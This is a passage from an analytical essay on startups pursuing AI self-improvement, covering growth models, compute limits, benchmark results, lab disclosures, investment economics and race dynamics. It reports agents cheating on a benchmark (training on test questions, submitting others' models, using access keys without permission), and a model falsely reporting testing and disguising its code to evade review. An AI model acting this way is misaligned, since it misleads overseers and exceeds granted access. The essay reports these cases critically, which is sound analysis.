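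| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 24 months | 48 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so even the slowest case would transform the industry within 20 years, though the rate of improvement would fall over time. A company's investors might be happy with that, but it is not the runaway process that Good described.

One or two doublings would not be enough to distinguish these cases, because a new batch of chips or a lucky idea could easily make a difference of a few weeks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while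 it is below 1, for example because the developer keeps buying more chips.

### The length of each pass

Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 15 years in the first case, because the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Forethought argues that this result is partly an artefact of treating improvement as continuous. A real loop improves in steps of finite size, so efficiency is still finite after any finite number of them.

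To reach infinity, a loop would have to fit infinitely many passes into a limited time. For example, if the first pass took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, all of them would fit into four years. But training a model takes time, and that time can only be shortened so far. If every pass takes at least a week, growth cannot become infinite, though it can still be faster than exponential for a while if each pass brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

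This does not count against any company in this comparison, since none needs infinite growth to succeed, but it does mean that how long each pass takes matters almost as much as the gain. A loop that improves its agents by 2 percent a week would make them 2.8 times as good in a year, compared with 1.5 times for one that improves them by 50 percent a year. Recursive and Discovery Loop can run short passes on small models, whereas Ricursive's hardware loop has to wait for a factory.

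### The compute objection

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, which the simple model leaves out when it assumes that more researchers mean proportionally more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If a laboratory doubled its AI researchers but ran no more experiments, many of them might be idle.

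Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to find a better mixture of training data for a small model that reads images and text. The agent could work for up to two hours at a time, but had to wait about 38 hours for the result of each training experiment. If the experiments ran one after another and the agent used its full two hours each time, each pass would take about 40 hours. An agent that thought instantly would shorten that to 38 hours, while a training method that was twice as fast would shorten it to 21.

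Waiting for experiments can turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. Suppose AI researchers and experiments matter equally, so that doubling only the researchers raises $R$ by 41 percent instead of 100. The effective value of $\lambda$ for AI researchers then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, instead of 7 percent less time.

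The usual reply is that better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can train twice as many small models. The number of experiments then doubles along with the number of researchers, so $R$ doubles after all and the loop speeds up again. In the Hugging Face example, the training method that cuts the pass to 21 hours is this kind of improvement.

The reply holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But as models improve, answering the important questions may require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some methods help little until a developer has enough computing power to use them.

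To show how much this could matter, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is training computation. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 100 changes nothing, because $T$ is still 10. Doubling $T$ would then raise capability fourfold. In that case, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would develop algorithms that it could not use.

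Nobody has settled how far chips and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from how laboratories responded to changing prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The proposed alternative is to run an experiment in which research teams are randomly assigned different amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive, but laboratories could run a cheaper version with AI agents in place of people.

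### What this means for a small company

In the simple model, a laboratory with 100 times as many chips as a startup improves its software about 16 times as fast from the same starting point ($100^{0.6}$ is about 16). The ratio is smaller than 100 because the larger laboratory duplicates more of its own work. The startup therefore makes about six times as much progress per chip, but it still falls further behind.

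If the compute objection is right, a startup cannot overcome its compute limit by having cleverer agents run more of the research. The agents would generate far more ideas than it could test, so the most valuable skill would be predicting which few deserve an experiment. A startup whose agents had unusually good judgement could still do well, which is one reason evidence about judgement matters more than the number of experiments.

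If the reply is right, every algorithmic gain lets the startup do more with the same chips. But if the method became public, the large laboratory would gain equally and keep its 100-fold advantage. A startup therefore benefits more from discoveries it can keep secret. Recursive gave up some of that benefit when it released its code, although publishing made its results much easier to believe.

Scale-dependent progress would be the worst case for startups. They could not afford the experiments that reveal the best methods for large models, and they would gain less from those methods even if someone else published them. Large laboratories have another feedback loop, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, while a startup without customers has to raise that money from investors.

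The most promising work for a small company is therefore on parts of AI development where cheap tests are informative and the results apply to models of any size. GPU kernels and agent scaffolds both fit that description fairly well, but they may also be among the first areas where improvement stops.

### Spurts that run out

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. This could produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI has improved less begin to limit it.

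Ricursive's hardware loop has the same kind of limit, because faster design helps little once manufacturing takes up most of the cycle. If half the cost of a training run goes on operations that agents cannot optimise, improving the other half can at most double training efficiency.

Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however capable the agent that rewrites it. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

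Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents will help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Choices about a model's architecture are harder to check because a good comparison may need a large training run. The startups have published results mainly on the easily checked tasks. A company's first-year results could therefore look like the start of an acceleration even if its improvement loop would stall in the second year.

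A loop could also speed up for a long time without making the agents much better at other kinds of work. They might become superb at optimising training code but remain poor at judging legal arguments or running laboratory experiments. That would still be recursive self-improvement under the definition used here, but it would be worth much less than the general superintelligence that Recursive and Ineffable describe.

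### How well agents can post-train a model

Post-training is a good place to look for evidence because it is a whole stage of AI development, not just one script. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how well agents could post-train a model on their own. They gave each agent a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no training data or starter code. Each agent faced all 28 pairings of four models with seven tests, which ranged from school mathematics to medical conversations.

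One agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, had to teach a Google model to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and began training on more than 200,000 examples. The run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38 percent complete. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and completed a run, but the finished model wouldn't load because a file was missing. Once the agent fixed this, the model scored 28.7 percent on 150 test problems. After one more training run, it scored 37.3 percent. The agent's own use of AI cost $4.62.

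The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent across all the combinations. The untrained models averaged 7.5 percent, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1 percent.

The official models are a demanding standard but not a fair measure of what people could do under the agents' conditions. Teams of specialists built them with thousands of chip hours, though they had to make models that were good at many things, while each agent could concentrate on one test. The most useful comparison would be a human engineer with ten hours and one chip, but PostTrainBench has no such result.

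The 23.2 percent also makes the agents look slightly better than they were. Rank and colleagues found that the untrained models scored 18.1 percent when shown a few worked examples before each question. About two thirds of the best agent's improvement could therefore have come from teaching models to answer in the right format, which is much easier than teaching them to reason.

The agents beat official models in a few narrow cases. One was function calling, which means giving software a correctly formatted command, and success at it is unusually easy to check. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89 percent on this task, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version.

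Agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded an already post-trained model and submitted it as their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for cheating, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. In a closed loop, a successor that had only memorised the test might go unnoticed, and the next pass would start from a system no better than its predecessor.

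### The latest PostTrainBench scores

Scores have risen quickly since that paper appeared in March 2026. The newer figures below come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, who ran the same seven tests or collected results on them. The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained and official models each agent closed.

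| Agent | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (best in March) | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

The share of the gap closed by the best system doubled in eight months. Agents are catching up fastest on tasks where a correct answer has a fixed form, such as function calling, where TrainExplorer scored 92 percent, again above the official models' 85 percent. It scored much lower than the official models on competition mathematics (11 percent against 29) and creative writing (35 percent against 70).

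TrainExplorer is a set of cooperating agents built around an existing model. It scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code when both used GLM-5.2. An ordinary agent tends to pick a familiar training method at the start and then adjust it, and Claude Code switched methods in only 9.5 percent of cases. TrainExplorer first consults a library of more than 300 research papers to find alternatives, and it switched in 37.5 percent. It also changes only one part of the procedure at a time to identify which change helped. In tests on one small model, removing the literature stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

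This supports several startups' claim that a good system around a model can add a lot. But TrainExplorer also depends on human research, like the speedrun agents that did much better when they could read other people's posts. It chooses well among known methods, but the supply of those methods will grow only as fast as somebody discovers new ones.

PostTrainBench is not recursive, because the small models that the agents train never become agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) comes closer by generating many post-training tasks, recording agents working on them, and using the records to train a model to do post-training. If that model could post-train its own successor better than it had been trained itself, the process would begin to be recursive.

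### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the feedback in AI research is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Unlike the simple model, their calculation allows for AI doing only part of the work. It multiplies three numbers, and progress speeds up by itself if the product exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research, which equals $\lambda/\beta$. When progress is steady, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of this return. The economists assume that both have been tripling each year, so the return is 1. On that estimate, a loop in which AI did all the research would be exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

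The second number is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and it is the least certain of the three. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Together, these estimates imply that the feedback sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

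Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The real figure is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 percent per point. Staff productivity is also only one input to research, so doubling it does not double the results.

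But the threshold is uncertain too, because it is based on algorithms improving threefold a year. Estimates range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all stages of training together. At 2.5-fold, the figure for pretraining the largest models, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the economists' figure of 9 percent. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have brought a gain of 19 percent.

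Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet strong enough therefore seems more likely than not to be right, but small errors in the underlying data could make it wrong. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. In a July note on an earlier version, METR (2026) lists several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, but says the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming. Its researchers "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

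### What the large laboratories report about themselves

The laboratories could reduce this uncertainty because they can see how much their own models contribute. So far they have published a few suggestive numbers, all self-reported.

| Company | What it reports | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026; for models from 2025 the figure was 50 percent | How much better the research became |
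| OpenAI | The share of research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | How much useful work the agents did |
| Google DeepMind | Self-improvement helped its latest Gemini models and sped up development | The size of the effect and the method |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Cunningham and colleagues, who consider them some of the best evidence for an acceleration. Anthropic's comparison is more informative because it concerns judgement, the part of research that people have been slowest to hand over to AI. If people and Claude were equally good in 2025, a rise to 64 percent is a clear but far from total lead for Claude. The figure depends on how Anthropic chose the decisions and judged which were better.

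OpenAI's figure measures an input. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less. The growth is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers value coding agents, which are presumably of some use. But it also makes the feedback look weaker in the economists' calculation. If research effort is rising much faster than they assumed and algorithms are not improving much faster, the return to research is lower.

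Google DeepMind's statement is the newest and the least specific. In a Financial Times interview published on November 30, 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed recent gains to advances in recursive self-improvement (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said these advances had sped up development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He also said that Google would keep people in charge of the process.

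Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he gave no details of the method and named other causes. He said much of the improvement came from investments and research bets Google had made six or seven months earlier. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. The interview does not make clear whether self-improvement accounted for most of the gain or a small part.

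In an earlier and more concrete example from Google, AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, made one important component of Gemini 23 percent faster in 2025. Gemini therefore helped to make Gemini, as recursive self-improvement requires. But a faster component saves much less than 23 percent of a whole training run, and the result does not show whether the next Gemini was better at finding such savings.

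METR welcomes what the laboratories have released and thinks they could publish much more. The economists ask for, among other things, how fast a laboratory's algorithms improve, how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. A laboratory could publish all of this without revealing the advances themselves. Startups could publish the same numbers, and might find them easier to collect because they have fewer projects under way.

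### Five questions to ask of any claim

The model and the evidence suggest five questions for any company that says its AI improves AI.

1. **Does the gain transfer to larger models?** If it works only on a tiny model, it may be worth little to anyone training a large one.
2. **Does the improved system run the next pass?** Otherwise $R$ does not rise with $A$, and the company has automated some research without closing the loop.
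3. **Do the gains per pass hold up?** A company should report several passes with the same computing budget, including those that failed. If later passes cost more, it should say so, because a growing budget can hide a slowing loop.
4. **Who selected the results?** A company should choose its measure before it sees the results, or let somebody else choose.
5. **Can others repeat them?** Outsiders need the code or the model, and enough information about costs to know whether they are spending the same amount.

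The Hugging Face experiment shows why the fourth question matters even when nobody is trying to mislead. Its agent trained 19 models and devised its own overall score, which it revised several times. Run 11 was the best by that score. Both scoring methods were reasonable, but switching to the average that the human team used made run 5 the best and raised the result from 58.8 to 62.8 percent.

The agent also found a fault in one test's scoring rule, which accepted "B. Explanation" as an answer but rejected the same text with a line break after the letter. Under the faulty rule, run 5 scored 64.6 percent, below the human-made baseline's 69.2. After the correction, run 5 scored 77.6 percent and the baseline 76.0. A loop that used the original scores could have discarded a real improvement.

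The table applies the five questions to what the startups have published. It also includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the university project behind Recursive's approach, because its results answer the second question better than any company's. Noeri and Ineffable are missing because neither has published results from the system it is building.

| Result | Transfers to larger models? | Runs the next pass? | Gains per pass hold up? | Who selected the results? | Can others repeat them? |
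|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold also helped a newer model | Yes, but only the scaffold changed | Scores kept rising over 80 rounds | The researchers, on public tests | Yes, but a run takes about two weeks |
| Recursive, June benchmarks | Not shown | No | One result per benchmark | The company, on public tests | Yes, the code is public |
| Mirendil-Base | Larger models still in training | Not shown | Only one project so far | The company, on its own test | Not yet |
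| Discovery Loop, 5,000 loops | Not published | "Starting to", according to Dean | Not published | The company, with unnamed metrics | No |
| Ricursive, Ripple-65B | No chip design results | Not shown | Only one release so far | The company, on a public test | The score, but not the cost |

No company has yet published results from a series of passes, so the column on gains is the emptiest. A fairly short series could be enough to fill it. In the two worked cases, the first doubling takes 12 months. The sixth takes 8.5 months if the loop is speeding up and 24 months if it is slowing down. A startup could collect that much evidence far sooner if its loops run in days on problems small enough to repeat.

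## The case for funding a lab with no product

Several investors have published their reasons for backing these startups: GV for Recursive, Sequoia Capital for Ricursive, and Hamid of Kleiner Perkins and two partners at Andreessen Horowitz for Mirendil. These posts are partly advertisements, and none makes the whole case. Together they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI can soon do much of AI research.
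2. A small team can lead in this, even though the large laboratories have far more computing power.
3. The team can keep its lead and sell it.
4. The possible gain is large enough to justify a low chance of success.

The company can succeed only if the first three premises all hold, so doubt about any of them lowers its chances. The fourth is about how low those chances can go before the investment stops making sense.

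### Can AI do enough of the research?

In June 2026 Hamid wrote that models were showing the first real signs of doing meaningful AI research: "Not assisting. Doing it." Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a more cautious assessment of its best model, Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, concludes that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case the model reported end-to-end testing that it had not done. In another it tried to present its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

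Anthropic had used the model extensively before release and had a commercial reason to praise it, so this is strong evidence against Hamid's wording. But the investors don't need AI to replace senior researchers today. Venture funds usually have about ten years to return their backers' money, and the best agents' results on post-training tasks improved greatly in 2026 alone.

The first premise is therefore the easiest to accept, but it is the least useful for choosing a company because better research agents also help the large laboratories.

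### A small team against the large laboratories

In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) explain why Andreessen Horowitz invested and concede most of the objection to the second premise. They write that training the largest models costs tens of billions of dollars and that the big laboratories' advantage "is only compounding". Most of those laboratories have already built some version of Mirendil's platform for their own staff.

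The two partners point out that Harsh Mehta, Mirendil's co-founder, was working alone when he started Anthropic's automated research platform. His example suggests that a few people can build such a system, though he had Anthropic's models and chips. It also suggests that a competitor could build one quickly.

Their other example is Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It first used other developers' models, then built its own on top of open ones, and now pretrains frontier models at SpaceX. The early steps show that a small company can move into model development. The last step is weaker evidence because Cursor took it inside a much larger company.

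GV instead replies that the industry needs "orthogonal S-curves" to complement pretraining. Technologies usually follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. If pretraining is levelling off and self-improvement is a separate curve that has barely started, the large laboratories' lead in pretraining matters less. Low (2026) reports that many leading researchers think models like ChatGPT have reached a dead end. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also working on self-improvement, so they would not start behind on this curve.

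Mirendil has a stronger case for funding than Recursive because it only has to be the best company selling research tools to outsiders, and doesn't have to beat Anthropic at AI research. Bornstein and Aubakirova argue that the large laboratories have little incentive to equip their competitors. Recursive wants to reach superintelligence first, which puts it in direct competition with those laboratories.

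### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has said it is standard practice to ban the use of its models to build competing products, according to vc.ru's *Стартап Mirendil, разрабатывающий ИИ-инструменты, которые ускоряют создание других ИИ-моделей, привлёк $200 млн*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic began enforcing its rule through the model itself with Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026.

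Anthropic at first enforced the restriction secretly. When Fable 5 detected a request about developing frontier language models, it still answered, but Anthropic had made the answer less helpful. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original system card passage. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the restriction visible.

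The revised system card, dated June 11, confirms both the restriction and the change. Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests, flag attempts to accelerate frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated reason by default.

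Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, so Bornstein and Aubakirova's statement that the model "blocked advanced AI research" is too broad. But Anthropic's three examples of what the classifiers target are pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Mirendil works on pretraining pipelines, Discovery Loop has built software for large computing clusters, and Ricursive works on chip design. Even a narrow restriction could therefore affect these startups more than almost anyone else.

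Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, complained that the model would refuse to help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The rule on frontier models does not single out such work, although Fable 5 had separate limits on biology. Anthropic admits that it favoured broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, so some harmless requests probably triggered the classifiers.

Anthropic says its motive is safety, because it does not want to speed up developers whose safeguards may be weaker. Critics quoted by Goldman were unconvinced. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still lets itself use its best model for frontier research, which increases the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the hidden version strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos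 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but defends Anthropic's right not to help competitors, even for commercial reasons.

The restriction's effect matters more to an investor than its motive. It supports Mirendil's claim that outsiders need another supplier, but it also makes Mirendil's own work harder, because its agent platform, Lor, runs partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic said Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8, so a startup sent back to the older model would lose a good deal of capability and would still be subject to the ban on building competing models.

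Open models are the obvious alternative. Bornstein and Aubakirova say Chinese models currently fill this gap but are probably not the long-term solution. Until Mirendil's own models are good enough, its independence from the large American laboratories may depend on which models Chinese developers release.

### Keeping a lead and selling it

Hamid writes that "the loop is the product". A working improvement loop would be worth more to a company than any single model, provided nobody else could get one.

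A startup with no sales has to publish results to persuade investors and recruits, and each publication helps its competitors, as Recursive's released code does. The speedrun results suggest that competitors with ordinary coding agents might catch up even without that code.

Know-how also leaves with staff. Investors value Mirendil's founders largely for what they learned at Anthropic. Mirendil's researchers could likewise take what they learn to a competitor, and California, where the company is based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining one. Mirendil had just over 20 employees in September, according to Inc. Russia, so it could lose a large share of its know-how with each departure.

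The investors' best reply is that a head start is worth more when progress is faster. If a startup stays six months ahead of a competitor, its software is 41 percent more efficient when efficiency doubles every year, and four times as efficient when it doubles every three months. The startup might also keep private records of thousands of failed experiments, which would save it from repeating them. But the argument holds only if the startup's loop is faster than its competitors', and a large laboratory that copied the method could run it on many more chips.

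Even a lasting lead might not be very profitable. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, asks in *Is It a Bubble?* (2025) whether AI will be a monopoly or a commodity that many firms sell at low prices. If several companies sell similar research agents, most of the benefit will go to their customers.

Ricursive has the most conventional answer to this problem. Sequoia Capital's case for the company does not depend on superintelligence. Cadence and Synopsys, which sell chip design software, each have annual revenue of $5 billion to $6 billion and a market value of about $90 billion to $100 billion, although such software accounts for only 5 to 15 percent of the cost of designing a chip. Labour costs far more, so a company that automated that work could earn more than either of them, though it would still have to win over their customers.

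### The break-even chance

The fourth premise can be put into numbers. If investors buy shares at a valuation of $V$, later rounds reduce their stake to a fraction $d$ of what it was, and the company is worth $X$ if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, they break even on average when the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{V}{dX}$$

Recursive's investors paid $650 million for about 14 percent of the company, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. If later rounds halve their stake to 7 percent and success makes the company worth $500 billion, their shares would be worth about $35 billion, or 54 times what they paid. To break even on average, they need at least a 1.9 percent chance of success, before allowing for time or risk.

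The $500 billion is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table changes only that number.

| Value if Recursive succeeds | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 18.6% |
| $100 billion | 9.3% |
| $250 billion | 3.7% |
| $500 billion | 1.9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.9% |

Investors also expect a return for the years they wait. If they require 20 percent a year and success takes eight years, the $500 billion case needs about an 8 percent chance of success instead of 1.9 percent.

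Whether 1.9 percent is realistic depends on the first three premises. Jeff Clune estimates a 50 percent chance of self-improving AI within five years. Suppose that if this happens, Recursive has a 10 percent chance of leading, and that if it leads, it has a 40 percent chance of keeping the lead and making money from it. Multiplying the three gives 2 percent, just enough to break even. If the chance of leading is only 5 percent, the result is 1 percent and the investment loses money on average.

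Nobody can tell those two cases apart from the available evidence. The calculation therefore shows that $4.65 billion is not an absurd price, but cannot show that it is a good one.

Marks calls this kind of reasoning "lottery-ticket thinking". His example is Etched, a chip startup that raised $120 million. A 0.1 percent chance of becoming worth $1 trillion would make the company worth $1 billion on average, more than eight times the investment. He accepts that good venture capitalists calculate this way, but warns that a trillion-dollar prize can make almost any bet look sensible.

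For simplicity, Marks assumes in his example that the $120 million buys the whole company. If it bought only 10 percent, the stake would be worth $100 million on average, and the bet would lose money.

Ricursive's investors need a higher chance of success, but that success can be more ordinary and doesn't require superintelligence. The company was last valued at $4 billion. If it became worth $95 billion, about as much as Cadence or Synopsys, and later rounds halved the investors' stake, they would need an 8.4 percent chance of that outcome to break even on average. That is a high chance for a company with no announced customers.

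### What limits the loss

The calculation so far assumes that investors lose everything if the company fails. If they expected to get half their money back, the break-even chance in the $500 billion case would fall from 1.9 to 0.9 percent. They could recover money if a larger company bought the startup or paid to hire its team, or if they sold their shares at a higher price before the failure became clear.

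An acquisition can repay investors even at a price far below the last valuation. Suppose Recursive sold for $1 billion, about a fifth of its valuation. A 14 percent share of that would be $140 million. But if its investors hold standard preferred shares and nobody ranks ahead of them, they could take back their $650 million first, leaving $350 million for everyone else.

**Hiring the team** is less reliable. The closest precedent is Inflection AI, which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni discusses in *The Virgin Unicorns*. Inflection raised $1.5 billion, and in 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology, leaving the company as a shell. Etzioni does not give the price of the deal and counts it among his cautionary tales.

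Investors recover money from such a deal mainly through the licence fee and the cash left in the company. If researchers leave for a competitor one at a time, there may be no fee. To cover the investors' $650 million, a buyer of Recursive's launch team would have to pay roughly $25 million per person, or less if the company still had cash. The founders might also accept a deal that is bad for investors, since a new employer can pay them directly.

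**Selling shares at a higher price** has the most encouraging recent examples, at least on paper. Mirendil's reported valuation rose fivefold between June and November. Flapping Airplanes, which also has no product, was worth $6 billion in October, four times its January valuation, according to Stanciuc.

A higher valuation does not give earlier investors cash, however, because the money in a new round usually goes to the company. If Mirendil's $5 billion valuation includes the new money, as Inc. Russia reported during the negotiations, its seed investors could recover their whole investment by selling a quarter of their stake, but only if they found a buyer at that price. Kleiner Perkins bought more shares instead.

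Startups may also not get the valuations reported during talks. Marks notes that Thinking Machines Lab was in early talks at a valuation of roughly $50 billion in November 2025. Etzioni's list, compiled at least six months later, still gives $12 billion as the company's most recent confirmed valuation. This is a reason for caution about the $50 billion valuation that Discovery Loop was reportedly seeking.

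All three protections could fail at the same time. If investors lost confidence in AI, large companies would have less money for acquisitions, fewer of them would pay high prices for researchers, and few people would want the shares. The protections are therefore much more useful when one startup fails in a healthy market than in a crash. Phillips (2026), in *Howard Marks*, reports that a common measure of American share prices relative to past profits stood at 42 in June 2026, close to its dot-com peak of 44.

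### The bubble objection

Several experienced investors think prices for startups like these no longer reflect what the companies are likely to earn. In October 2025 Bryan Yeo, the chief investment officer of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, warned of "a little bit of a hype bubble" in early-stage investing, where he said any startup with an AI label could be valued at a huge multiple of its revenue. At the same event Todd Sisitsky, president of the investment firm TPG, called valuations of $400 million to $1.2 billion per employee "breathtaking", according to *AI Startup Valuations Raise Bubble Fears as Funding Surges*, a SoylentNews repost of a Reuters report. Three months later, Ricursive's valuation per employee in its Series A was in that range.

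Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, said in mid-2026 that prices were becoming "untethered from reality" and reminded him of 2021 (Weber and Dotan, 2026, *Tech Investors Will Be Sweating the Dog Days of Summer*). His view deserves attention because he makes this kind of investment for a living. Marks sees billion-dollar seed rounds as an extreme example of speculation and cites Thinking Machines, which reportedly raised $2 billion without telling investors what it planned to build. The companies in this comparison have said more about their plans, though Discovery Loop's and Ineffable's are still quite vague.

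Etzioni makes the most detailed case. He lists twelve AI labs, including Recursive, Ricursive and Ineffable, that have no commercial product and are together valued at about $127 billion. He calculates that if investors want ten times their money and only one lab succeeds, that lab has to be worth about $1.3 trillion. That figure depends heavily on the tenfold target. An investor who bought the same percentage of all twelve would break even with one winner worth $127 billion, or $254 billion if later rounds halved the stake.

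A portfolio like that works only if it contains the winner. Marks quotes his colleague Bob O'Leary, who points out that early leaders in web search and social media, such as Lycos and MySpace, lost to later companies. Here the winner could be a startup that does not exist yet, or it could be Anthropic or Google, whose shares already cost far more.

Etzioni compares the labs to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they sell anything. Over half of the 319 biotech firms in one study of stock market listings failed, but the group still created more than $100 billion in net value for shareholders. However, biotech investors usually release money in stages as a drug passes its tests, while AI investors have been paying large sums at once based on the founders' records.

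Staged funding would suit an improvement loop unusually well, because a company could run the loop several times on a small budget before asking for more. An AI lab might object that it has to buy computing power early and cannot recruit well if its funding could stop after one bad result. Mirendil raised its money in two rounds, which resembles staged funding, but reports of a $5 billion valuation appeared in September, before the company published its first results in October. Its investors may have seen those results privately, but outsiders could not check what the investors were paying for.

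OpenAI is investors' favourite example of a lab that succeeded without an early product. According to Etzioni, it spent seven years without a consumer product, and then its revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $10 billion in three years. Investors who had insisted on early sales would have missed it. But OpenAI is famous because it succeeded, so while its example shows that such a result is possible, it is little evidence of how often it happens.

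In the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, defends bubbles because they direct large amounts of money into new technology, and says AI is "underhyped, not overhyped". Marks partly agrees. He thinks a bubble around a real technology can speed up progress while destroying investors' wealth. So Schmidt's defence is a reason for society to welcome the spending, but not for any particular fund to pay these prices.

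Fund managers can also have good reasons to join a bubble they recognise. Weber and Dotan describe how investors who held back from AI looked foolish when their competitors' holdings rose in value, and cite the investor Charles Hudson's view that joining a bubble is a better career move than sitting it out. A manager who misses the next OpenAI may struggle to raise another fund, while one who loses money alongside every other well-known firm has an easier excuse. Some of the money in these rounds may therefore come from managers who fear missing out, even if they doubt one or more of the four premises.

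## How the money bears on the race between developers

The investors' calculations cover only gains and losses to shareholders. If their money leads AI developers to take less care, some of the harm will fall on people who own no shares. This is the worry behind race dynamics, in which competition makes developers move faster or take less care than they would alone. A newly funded startup could add to the race by competing itself, hiring researchers away from the large laboratories, publishing methods that others adopt, or pushing those laboratories to match it. All four effects are probably small today, because no startup is close to the leading developers. But most existing safety rules would not cover a startup that caught up.

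### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works safely.

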